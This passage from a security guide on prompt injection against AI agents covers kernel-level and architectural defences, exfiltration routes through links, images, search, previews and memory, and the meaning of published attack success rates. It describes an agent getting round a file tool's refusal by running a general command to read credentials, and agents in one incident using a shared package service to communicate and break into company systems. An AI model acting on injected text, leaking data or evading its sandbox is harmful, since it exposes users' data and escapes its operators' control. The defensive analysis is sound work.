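3. If the worker wants to take an action with side effects, a separate model checks the action against the user's request, without seeing the tool's output. If the check fails, another model removes anything that looks like an instruction from the output, and the worker tries again.
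4. The main agent receives the extracted fields, and the software discards the worker's context.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys reduced the attack success rate from 30.7% to 0.8% and completed 64.4% of tasks, slightly more than the undefended agent. Shorter contexts seem to help the model stay on task. Without the checks in step 3, only 2.2% of attacks succeeded, but task completion fell to 56.1%. Against the full system, an automated attacker that kept revising its text succeeded in 2.1% of attempts overall and 6.9% on the banking tasks.

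In these results, AgentSys is much better than CaMeL at completing tasks, but it offers no comparable guarantee. A text field can still carry an instruction to the main agent, which can use all its tools. The software accepts any valid JSON without enforcing the requested fields, and the check on side effects relies on a language model, which can be wrong. AgentSys is a good way to reduce exposure, and a team could add labels to it so that a name extracted from a stranger's email would still count as untrusted.

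### Enforcement by the operating system

A check on tool calls can use only the information in the call. This is enough for a tool that emails a stated address, but a coding agent often has a tool that runs any command. A command to run a project's tests doesn't show which files the tests will open or which servers they will contact. The operating system can observe both, because programs must go through its core, the kernel, to open a file or make a connection.

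*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* describes Argus, a system that checks these requests on Linux without requiring changes to the agent.

1. Argus records what the user types. A model lists the files and servers that the request names, and software discards anything that isn't in the user's own words.
2. Ordinary work in the project folder goes ahead, as do connections to servers the company has approved.
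3. Argus pauses riskier operations that the request doesn't cover, such as sending data to an unapproved server or changing files elsewhere on the machine.
4. It also marks any program that reads a file of credentials, and follows the mark to other programs and files. A marked program can't automatically send data even to an approved server.
5. If fixed rules can't settle a case, a separate language model decides. Argus stops only the offending program, so the agent can try another way.

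The researchers tested Argus on ORBIT, their own benchmark, in which agents run real commands. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of five runs.

| Model | Attack success without Argus | Attack success with Argus | Tasks completed with Argus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 96.8% |
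| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 97.6% |

Argus hardly affected the agents' ordinary work, though it raised false alarms in 27.9% of harmless runs with GLM-5.2. For GPT-5.1, the drop from 97.3% to 38.9% slightly overstates the improvement. Judging by the results for each type of attack, the 38.9% includes 15 failed attempts to disable Argus, while the 97.3% includes no such attempts. Without them, the rate with Argus is about 44%.

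Argus was most effective against attacks that ran unusual commands or read credentials. It was much weaker against hostile text in files, search results and web pages, where three of the four models resisted only 20% to 47% of attacks. Those attacks used the same file reads and web requests as ordinary work, so Argus often couldn't enforce a firm boundary and relied on the language model in step 5, which can make mistakes.

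With GPT-5.1, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on ORBIT and prevented 54.8% of attacks, a far smaller share than on AgentDojo. A likely reason is that a single tool for running commands hides much of what CaMeL's policies would need to check.

Operating-system checks have the opposite weakness, because at the kernel level an email to a colleague and an email to a stranger may both appear as encrypted connections to the same mail service. Argus also can't detect false content in a file the user asked the agent to edit, and it doesn't follow a task from one independent agent to another. An agent that both runs commands and sends email therefore needs checks at both levels.

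Isolation can also fail through a service that the agent is allowed to use. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines an incident in which OpenAI was running agents in separate isolated environments, with some of the models' safeguards switched off. No outsider was directing the agents. The environments shared a service for downloading software packages, which the agents used to communicate with one another and reach the internet. They then broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Blocking direct connections didn't prevent this, because the package service could make connections on the agents' behalf. A company that lets an agent download packages should therefore check what else the download service can contact, and whether one agent can leave data there for another.

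## Working out what an attacker can reach through each input

The inventory shows which channels strangers can write to. The harm a stranger could do through a channel depends on what the agent can do after reading it, so the next step is to pair each source with the sinks available in the same session.

### Tracing the paths

1. Choose a channel that strangers can write to.
2. List the private data that the agent has in its context window, or could fetch, during a session that reads this channel.
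3. List every action the agent could take in that session. Include whatever the application does with the agent's output, such as loading images.
4. For each action, note what would change and who would receive data or see the effect.
5. Trace the steps from the channel to the action, and mark each point where software or a person could stop the attack. If only the model's judgement stands in the way, treat the path as open. How often the model would resist is a separate estimate.

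The fictional office assistant has seven channels that strangers can write to. If it can take six kinds of action, there are 42 pairs of channel and action to check. A single restriction on an action can block all seven channels from reaching it, which reduces the work.

Tracing paths to the data is safer than relying on the limits of a particular tool. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes PromptArmor's November 2025 demonstration of an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding editor. The attacker controlled a web page that the agent read as a guide. Antigravity's file tools refused to open a credentials file, so the agent read it by running a general command. It could then send the credentials out through the browser, because the default list of permitted sites included a service where anyone can record incoming requests. Google already listed this kind of data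 theft as a known issue that it was working to fix.

### Sinks that are easy to miss

Most teams will think of email and payments. The actions in this table look more like reading or housekeeping.

| Action | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Opening a link | The website receives the full address, including any private data in it |
| Displaying an image | The user's application requests the image's address, with the same result |
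| Running a search | The query leaves the company, and some search tools also open web addresses |
| Messaging the user | The mail or chat program may load images or link previews automatically |
| Writing to a shared file | Guests can read it, and other agents may act on it |
| Saving to memory | An attacker's text can influence later sessions |

A link can disclose information without any attack. In an example from OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*, ChatGPT uses the fact that a user lives in London to answer their question about buying a car with a link to a London search page. Opening the link reveals to the car site where the user lives. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the URLs visitors request. An attacker who gets an agent to open a URL containing private data can therefore read the data in the log.

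In 2025, Noma Security showed how an image could leak data from Salesforce's agent. The attacker only had to fill in a web form for prospective customers. When an employee asked the agent about the enquiry, it added an image to its answer, and the image's URL contained other customers' email addresses. Salesforce allowed images only from approved domains, but one of these had expired and the researchers had bought it. Salesforce corrected the list and stopped the agent from producing links to untrusted domains.

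Search tools can be both a source of hostile instructions and a sink through which data leaves. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) describes a test agent that read a hostile blog post with its web search tool, then used the same tool to send company data to the attacker's server. Notion's agent had a similar flaw in September 2025. Its search tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms, so a PDF from a stranger could make the agent send out a client list as a query.

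Even a message to the agent's own user can leak data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's inbox without approval, and when the user opened those emails, images in them contacted outside servers. The leaked data could include links for downloading the user's files without logging in. In chat programs that show link previews, data can leak without the user opening anything, because the program fetches the linked page as soon as the message arrives. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw was exposed to this by default when people used it through Telegram.

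Previews can also expose an agent to hostile text. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) put instructions in the titles and descriptions that software uses to build previews, and tested an agent running a small open model. The agent leaked data in about 89% of 480 runs. Checks on its visible answer missed 95% of the successful leaks, because the data had left in a background request. Network restrictions worked better against leaks than defensive instructions in the prompt.

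### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a quick test for data theft. An agent is at risk if it combines three capabilities:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

If an agent can access private data, reads text an attacker can write, and can send data out, the attacker's text can make it fetch private data and send it away. Removing any one of these three capabilities prevents this kind of theft. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such flaws since April 2023. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave.

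Users can recreate the problem by combining tools from different suppliers, and no single supplier can fix the combination. Even one tool may be enough to cause it. GitHub's MCP server could read both strangers' issues and private repositories, and it could create pull requests that could disclose what it had read.

The test is easy to remember and apply, but it covers only data theft. An agent that deletes a customer database after reading a hostile email does serious harm without sending data to anyone.

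### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers harmful changes as well. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three within a single context window shouldn't run autonomously. It needs at least supervision, through human approval or another reliable way of validating its actions.

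The form of the rule comes from Google's Chromium browser project. According to Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, the project has told its programmers since 2019 to combine no more than two of these three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

Meta's main addition to the trifecta is changing state, which includes deleting a file, placing an order or altering a setting. Meta also adds "sensitive systems", such as production servers, to private data, and for these the main worry may be damage. Because the limit applies to a session, a team can split a job between sessions as long as it controls what passes from one to the next.

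#### Three versions of an email assistant

Meta's example is Email-Bot, which summarises new mail, searches the existing inbox and sends replies. Without restrictions, it has all three properties, so a spam email could make it collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. Meta describes three ways to prevent this.

| Property removed | Meta's restriction | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
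| Untrustworthy input | The agent reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | Help with mail from new customers, applicants and other strangers |
| Sensitive access | The agent works without sensitive data, for instance in a test environment | Help with the real inbox |
| Free communication | The agent writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Unattended replies to everyone else |

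The trusted-senders version suits someone who mainly wants help with colleagues' mail, though stolen accounts and forwarded text can still bring in an attacker's words. *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a post on the security blog mbgsec, describes the further difficulty of telling untrusted spam from private email in the same inbox. The software has to do this before the agent reads anything, using evidence such as a verified sender address.

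Email-Bot would lose most of its function without access to sensitive data. A developer can test it on invented messages, but a real inbox contains private messages and accepts mail from strangers.

Most people would probably prefer to restrict communication, because the assistant can still read everything and write drafts. The restriction also has to cover images in summaries, as EchoLeak showed, and, under Meta's rule, changes such as deleting mail.

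Meta's other examples show that a team can narrow a property without removing it. A travel assistant reads the web and the user's private details, but a person confirms each booking, and the agent opens only web addresses from trusted sources, never ones it has composed itself. A research assistant browses freely in a sandbox that has none of the user's logged-in accounts. A coding agent with access to production systems reads only material that has been filtered by author. mbgsec doubts that this filter is practical for code, since most changes carry no digital signature to prove who wrote them.

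### Where the rule falls short

#### Harm without private data

Meta's original diagram marked each pair of properties as "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, liked the rule but objected that an agent with untrusted input and the ability to change things can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that any system that matters to the user's security counts as sensitive. An agent without sensitive access can therefore only make changes that do no serious damage, such as those inside a tight sandbox. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk" in the diagram.

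This answers the objection, but it makes the rule harder to apply. A public product catalogue is a sensitive system if an agent can change the prices, even though a team might reasonably describe it as not sensitive because everyone can already read it. So the team needs to check both whether reading each system would disclose anything and whether altering it would hurt anyone.

#### Influence that lasts beyond the session

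Suppose one session reads the web and saves notes to memory, with no access to private data. A later session reads those notes and the user's files and sends email, but opens no outside content. Each session seems to have only two properties, but together they let a stranger's text reach a session that can read the user's files and email them out. mbgsec asks whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state, and says this question will be crucial for agents that keep notes.

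*Always-On Agents* (2026) describes this as the typical attack on agents that keep state. Two recent benchmarks suggest that it can work quite often. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, tested five models on 486 cases involving shopping, travel and finance. The agent received the attacker's request in one session and a harmless request in the next, with only its stored state carried over. On average across models and settings:

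- the agent stored the attacker's material in 77% of cases
- when it had stored the material, a later session loaded it 86% of the time
- when a session had loaded it, the material affected the result 65% of the time.

The whole attack succeeded in 42% of cases. Planting a false fact worked 74% of the time, changing the agent's actions 36%, and changing its preferences 7%.

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether anyone would notice an agent following a rule it had saved from outside content. In one example, an outside note tells the agent to name a different company as the recipient in future expense summaries. The agent saves the rule, so its next summary names the wrong company even though the note has been removed. Across four combinations of agent and model, agents that had saved a rule from outside content followed it in 59% to 76% of later tests. In about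 56% of tests on average, the agent followed the rule, completed the user's task and behaved normally throughout. These figures exclude cases in which the agent never saved the rule, and the benchmark made saving more likely because the user's first task asked the agent to adopt a working convention.

Under the inheritance rule from the inventory, memory counts as untrustworthy input if any session that read outside content could have written to it. The later session that reads it then has all three properties and needs supervision. The same applies to files and database rows shared between sessions.

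#### Approval without reading

The Rule of Two allows all three properties under supervision, so it depends on the supervisor paying attention. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

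The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. But the test results are consistent with its data on real use, where users approve 97% of permission prompts, although most of these are probably safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. People seem to pay more attention when they have a few substantial decisions to make, so a team that relies on supervision should keep approval requests rare.

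The automated check might count as what Meta calls "another reliable means of validation", but it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

#### Meta's own limits

Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the principle of giving each program only the access it needs. Following the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or lesser effects of injection, such as misinformation in an answer. An agent that follows it can still fail if, for example, a user confirms a warning without thinking. Meta also expects the rule to suit some popular uses badly, such as background tasks where stopping to ask a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

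### Switching within a session

An agent can sometimes change configuration within a session. In Meta's example, it starts with internet access and no access to internal systems. When it needs them, the software disables communication and then grants access.

The switch has to last for the rest of the session, because the web pages are still in the context window. If the agent could go online again, text from one of those pages might make it send out what it has read since the switch. The software also has to stop the agent from changing anything that matters. The agent can then research a problem online, compare the findings with internal documents and report to the user, but somebody else has to act on the report. If the agent can save to memory or to a folder that guests can read, data may still leak later.

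### Safe Url and other controls at the sink

For web addresses, ChatGPT's Safe Url check on outgoing data works as follows.

1. A crawler, which works like a search engine's and has no access to users' conversations, builds an index of public web addresses.
2. When the agent is about to open an address automatically, software looks for that exact address in the index.
3. If the address is there, the agent opens it.
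4. If it isn't, Safe Url warns the user or blocks the request.

The reasoning is that an address already public independently of any conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites insufficient because many legitimate sites can redirect a visitor elsewhere and a strict list would produce too many warnings. According to OpenAI, the check covers page visits and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research.

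OpenAI claims only that Safe Url prevents the agent from quietly leaking user-specific data through the address itself. A page that passes the check can still contain false or hostile text. The agent's choice of public page can also reveal something about the user. For example, the car site's page for London may well be in the index, so ChatGPT could open it without a warning and disclose where the user lives.

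*OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, calls OpenAI's control a significant improvement but warns that small leaks remain possible. Every OpenAI product also has to adopt the control, and an earlier version was missing from the macOS and iOS apps. Actions that don't open a URL need separate controls.

Anthropic built a similar restriction into Claude's tool for fetching web pages. The tool was supposed to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but it also accepted links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul showed in 2026 that a hostile site could use those links to learn a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has fetched.

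ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode goes further and removes sinks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the mode limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also disables Deep Research and Agent Mode. With the mode on, search results may be out of date or missing. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that a hostile file can still cause a wrong answer, and that the setting doesn't change memory or Codex's network access.

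For company accounts, administrators decide which connected apps remain available. OpenAI advises them to treat even a trusted app as a possible source of sensitive data when the agent reads from it, and to judge a write action by who could see its effect. For example, adding a note to a private project file may be acceptable even if commenting on a public page isn't.

### What to remove first

If a path is too dangerous to leave open, the team should start with whatever the task needs least. For an assistant that reads mail and documents, a sensible order would be:

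1. **Adding tools.** An agent that can install plug-ins can give itself sinks that nobody has analysed. McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security firm Sophos, advises companies to end this ability now and have a person review each addition.
2. **Automatic requests.** The application can stop loading outside images and link previews, and the agent can stop opening addresses it has composed. Users lose little, and this closes paths from every channel. Willison considers the route out by far the easiest of the three parts of the trifecta to restrict.
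3. **Lasting changes after reading outside content.** The agent stops saving to memory and shared files in those sessions, so users have to save some notes themselves.
4. **Free choice of recipients and values.** The agent may write only to approved recipients, or only save drafts. For sensitive services, McKerchar recommends a separate program that holds the password and makes the network request, leaving the agent to choose from fixed tools and fill in their permitted fields. The agent can then no longer improvise with those services.
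5. **Private data the task doesn't need.** The agent gets one folder instead of the whole drive, or a browser that isn't logged in to anything.
6. **The untrusted channel.** This comes last because reading messages from strangers is often the reason for having the assistant.

What to restrict depends on the agent's job. A coding agent that maintains production systems has to be able to change them, so Meta's example restricts what it reads. If a coding agent does read outside material, Willison suggests giving it credentials only for non-production accounts with strict spending limits.

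If the task still needs all three properties, a person should approve the actions that are hard to reverse. If there are too many such actions to review properly, the company should have its staff do that part of the work instead of the agent.

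## Estimating how often an attack would succeed

A team tracing the paths from an agent's inputs to its actions treats a path as open if only the model's judgement could stop an attack. Models differ widely in how often they resist attacks, so the team also needs to estimate how often an attack on an open path would succeed. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or of test scenarios in which the attacker reaches their goal.

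Most published attack success rates for commercial models come from system cards, the documents in which AI companies describe how they tested a new model. These rates are easy to misread because the same model can have very different rates that are all correct. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic published rates of both 0% and 78.6%.

### Reading a reported rate

**Attempts or scenarios.** A scenario is one test situation, such as an agent summarising an inbox that contains a hostile email. The attacker usually gets several attempts at each scenario, with a different text each time. Suppose a test has ten scenarios with 100 attempts at each, and the attacker succeeds 50 times, always in the same two scenarios. The success rate is then 5% of attempts but 20% of scenarios. The 5% is closer to the chance that a single hostile email works, and the 20% is closer to the chance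 that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds.

A scenario counts as broken after one successful attack, so the share of scenarios broken can only rise with more attempts. A rate of 10% after ten attempts may therefore be worse than 30% after 200.

**Fixed or adaptive attacks.** In a fixed test, every model faces the same list of attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker revises the attacks in response to what the target does. Some tests fall in between. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a coding test of Claude Opus 5 in which an automated attacker practised on the test scenarios against earlier models before Anthropic used it on Opus 5. The attacker was therefore well adapted to the scenarios but not to the new model's particular weaknesses.

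**Safeguards.** Some attack success rates are for the model alone, while others are for a product with extra defences. Many of Anthropic's products run detectors called probes on tool results before the model acts on them. Auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. A company that connects the same model to its own software may have neither defence.

The attack success rate for one kind of input is poor evidence about the rate for another, because a model that resists hostile text in code may still follow it on a web page or a screen.

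Two of Anthropic's browser tests measure how often an attack succeeds once the agent has seen it. The earlier test counted only the attacks that each model encountered, and the test of Opus 5 used environments in which the model always views the attack. This is a sensible way to measure resistance, but a real agent will never open many of the pages an attacker has prepared, so a team has to estimate separately how often its agent will see an attack.

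Reported success rates also depend on what the testers count as success. Getting a chosen sentence into an answer is much easier than getting an agent to send a file, and the published tests of hostile images include both.

### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5

According to VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

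The last two percentages probably describe a small number of scenarios. They equal 11 out of 14 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later test of computer use has 14 scenarios. If the earlier test also had 14, a different outcome in one scenario would have moved the result by about seven percentage points. The 17.8% can't be a share of 14 first attempts, because no whole number out of 14 gives it. It is more likely an average over many attempts.

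Opus 5 followed in July 2026. The table gives Anthropic's results for it and three other Claude models, all with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts. The attacker had 200 attempts at each coding and computer-use scenario and ten at each browser scenario. The safeguards were probes for coding and computer use, and auto mode for the browser.

| Setting | Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
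|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Coding | Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Coding | Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 1.46% | 4 of 14 |
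| Computer use | Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 0.46% | 3 of 14 |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Browser | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Browser | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Which model best resists attack depends on the setting. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 is among the hardest to attack in coding, but nearly 30% of attempts against it succeed in the browser. Sonnet 5 does best in coding and the browser but falls behind Opus 5 in computer use. Coding results could therefore be a poor basis for choosing a model for a browser agent.

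The 0% for Opus 5 in the browser applies to the model with auto mode on. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios, or 15 when the model ran without extended thinking. Claude Cowork runs the probes even when auto mode is off. Anthropic gives no browser figure for that configuration, so people who use Cowork with auto mode off can't assume that the 0% applies to them.

Safeguards reduced the share of successful attempts in every row of the table, but in two rows the attacker broke more scenarios with safeguards on. Against Mythos 5, the attacker broke 8 coding scenarios without probes and 11 with them. The probes are unlikely to have made the model weaker. When successes are rare, luck partly determines which scenarios they fall in, so a difference of two or three scenarios means little.

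A 0% rate on coding attacks can also go out of date quickly. Opus 4.6 had a rate of 0% in February. In July, the automated attacker succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against its successor, Opus 4.8, and in 17.44% when the model ran without extended thinking. The newer model may have been weaker, but the test is at least as likely to have become harder.

#### The Gray Swan benchmark

The figures above compare Claude models with one another. To compare models across companies, Anthropic uses a benchmark it built with the security firm Gray Swan, other AI developers and the British and American government institutes that test AI. People competed to find attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, computer use and other tools. The testers then kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models.

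| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The Decoder also reports 2.8% for Claude Fable 5. The attacker succeeded on a single attempt 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

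The gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models is too large to dismiss. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have included some, so added defences didn't favour Claude. Still, a company that sells one of the models reported the results. The benchmark is also a fixed set of attacks that people had already found, so its results are useful for ranking models but probably too optimistic as a forecast.

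Even the ranking depends on where the attacks came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the models that competitors attacked to build the collection, so some of the attacks were developed against it. Anthropic therefore warns that Gemini's result isn't directly comparable with the others.

### Newer models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since those tests, and the published figures don't allow a like-for-like comparison.

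Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes. But Anthropic immediately warns that the model is more likely than previous ones to follow malicious instructions. A buyer should therefore look up the result for their own kind of agent rather than rely on the summary. The results also don't show how Claude Fable 5.2, a different model released in November, would perform.

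OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol had a robustness of 97.13% against indirect injection and 99.99% against direct injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The failure rate was therefore 2.87%, or about one test in 35, for indirect injection and 0.01%, or one in 10,000, for direct injection. The indirect rate, which is almost 300 times higher, is the one that matters for an agent reading strangers' text.

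The 2.87% is close to the 3.1% for a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol on the Gray Swan benchmark, and not far from the 2.0% for Opus 5 within 15 attempts. These figures can be compared only if the tests used the same attacks and counted them in the same way. Readers can check this in the section on prompt injection in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the company's account of the October update. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a similar section for the larger model released in September.

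Google has published less information that a threat model can use. VentureBeat compared the companies in February 2026 and found that Google had described Gemini 3 as more resistant to prompt injection than its predecessors but had given no absolute rates for each kind of input. OpenAI had given benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 without separating kinds of input or showing the effect of repeated attempts. VentureBeat advises customers to ask every supplier for both breakdowns and to treat a missing answer as a risk in itself.

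### Why 17.8% does not become certainty

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, p is 0.178. The formula predicts a 79% chance of success after eight attempts and 95% after 15. After 200, the predicted chance that every attempt has failed is about 1 in 10^17. In Anthropic's test, however, the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, about what the formula predicts after eight.

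The formula fails because it assumes that every scenario is equally easy. Suppose a test has two scenarios. In one, no attack ever works, and in the other, each attempt succeeds 35.6% of the time. The average for a single attempt is 17.8%, but even after 200 attempts the attacker will have broken only one of the two scenarios, or 50%. If scenario s has its own success rate p_s, the expected share of n scenarios broken after k attempts is

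(1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_s)^k]

For a given average, this share is highest when all the scenarios are equally easy. The more the successes cluster in a few scenarios, the further the share falls below the simple formula's estimate.

Opus 5's computer-use results are an extreme case. The attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of them succeeded, or about 15 in 2,800. All the successes came from a single scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. If every scenario had been equally easy to attack, the same overall success rate would have meant that the attacker broke about nine of them.

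Attempts at the same scenario aren't independent. An attacker who tries 200 variations on one idea has far fewer than 200 independent chances, because most of the variations will fail if the idea is bad. But if the attacker can see why an attempt failed, later attempts may be more likely to succeed.

An average rate can therefore hide conditions in which the agent is easy to attack. If an Opus 5 agent works in conditions like those of the one broken scenario, about 1 in 13 attempts would succeed, not 1 in 185. The team can't tell from the published average whether its agent works in such conditions, so it has to test the agent on the tasks the agent will do. The test should probably cover every common type of request, because the browser agent discussed earlier was far easier to mislead when its user had asked for replies than when the user had asked for a summary.

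### What zero successes can prove

Suppose each of the 129 browser scenarios were an independent random trial with the same true success rate p. The chance of seeing no successes at all would be (1 − p)^129. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with that result, set the chance to 5% and solve:

(1 − p)^129 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

Even under these ideal conditions, a result of 0 out of 129 would rule out rates above about 2.3% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 1% or 2%. A statistical shortcut for this, the rule of three, puts the upper limit at roughly three divided by the number of trials.

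Dividing three by the 129 scenarios is more cautious than dividing it by the 1,290 attempts (ten per scenario), which would give a limit of only about 0.23%. Ten attempts at one scenario share the same page, task and tools, so they provide much less information than ten attempts in different situations. On the same basis, the test of Claude Code's auto mode in which all 720 attempts failed had 72 scenarios, which gives a limit of about 4.1%.

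The 2.3% is still not a true upper limit for a real deployment, because its confidence level accounts only for chance variation in random sampling, and the scenarios weren't sampled at random. Anthropic's staff chose the 129 environments and professional testers supplied the attacks, whereas a random sample would be drawn from all the situations the agent will face and all the attacks people will use against it. No calculation can show how well the test scenarios represent a company's own inbox or next year's attackers.

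Real attackers also look for situations where an attack works and reuse them, rather than picking situations at random. If an agent has a weakness in one situation out of 500, a test of 129 situations may well miss it, but an attacker who finds it can exploit it in every later attack.

The real rate might also be lower than a test suggests. Anthropic calls its test conditions deliberately permissive, since the attacker can optimise against the exact scenarios and try many times. An outsider usually doesn't know how a company has set up its agent, and repeated failures may attract attention. This is true of most attackers, but less so of those who target a popular product. They can buy it, practise on their own account for as long as they like, and send the victim only the version that works.

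### Attackers who adapt

The strongest evidence against relying on fixed tests is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with methods that search for weaknesses specific to each defence, including automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. The reported attack success rates for most of these defences were originally near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

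The original tests may have been honest. A researcher who tests a new filter on known attacks will get a good score if the filter recognises them. But the people who wrote those attacks had never seen the filter. Once they have, they can look for attacks it doesn't recognise, and a defence that relies on recognition leaves them many possibilities to try.

The study is a limited guide to ordinary risk because its attackers had expertise, time and feedback from the system, and several of the defences were research prototypes. A rate above 90% is what a well-equipped attacker can eventually achieve, and few people who send hostile emails will put in that much work. But if an agent has access to something valuable, a team should assume that someone might make that effort.

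Tests can underestimate how often attacks succeed, even against a model trained to resist them. In OpenAI's 2026 bounty test of GPT-5-Mini, an outside researcher succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small sample of attempts, after a commissioned test had reported 0%.

Companies have begun to change their tests in response. Anthropic notes that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and it has stopped reporting an older benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Its earlier system cards included results from a live contest in which people attacked the newest model for rewards. Anthropic was still setting up the contest for Opus 5 when it published that model's card, so the July results don't include contest data.

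An adaptive test usually gives a higher attack success rate than a fixed one, which can mislead a buyer who compares suppliers. A supplier that reports 3% against a determined attacker may well have a safer product than one that reports 0% against a public list of attacks. The adaptive figure is also harder to reproduce because it depends on the attacker's skill, and a weak attacker may find fewer successful attacks than a good fixed collection contains. A report that calls its attacks adaptive should state how many attempts the attacker had, what feedback they received and whether they could practise against the finished defence.

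### How common attacks are

The harm from attacks depends on how often they are attempted as well as how often they succeed, so even a low success rate can matter if attacks are constant. It is much harder to establish how often an agent will read a hostile text than how often it would obey one.

The best count of attacks in a defined body of text is Nakibly and Babo's census of GitHub, which works out to about one attack per 3.3 million issues, pull requests and comments. This rate is a minimum, and it is averaged over millions of projects, most of which have no agent worth attacking. It would seriously underestimate the rate for a well-known project that runs an agent on every new issue.

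Commercial manipulation, such as the "Summarize with AI" links that Microsoft found, may be more common than theft. Many businesses have a reason to try it, and it carries less legal risk than stealing passwords. But Microsoft counted distinct prompts, each of which can appear in any number of emails, so the count doesn't give the share of emails that contain one.

Barracuda has reported phishing emails that contain hidden text meant for the recipient's AI assistant, which shows that criminals have added this technique to ordinary email fraud. Neither that report nor public incident lists show how many have done so.

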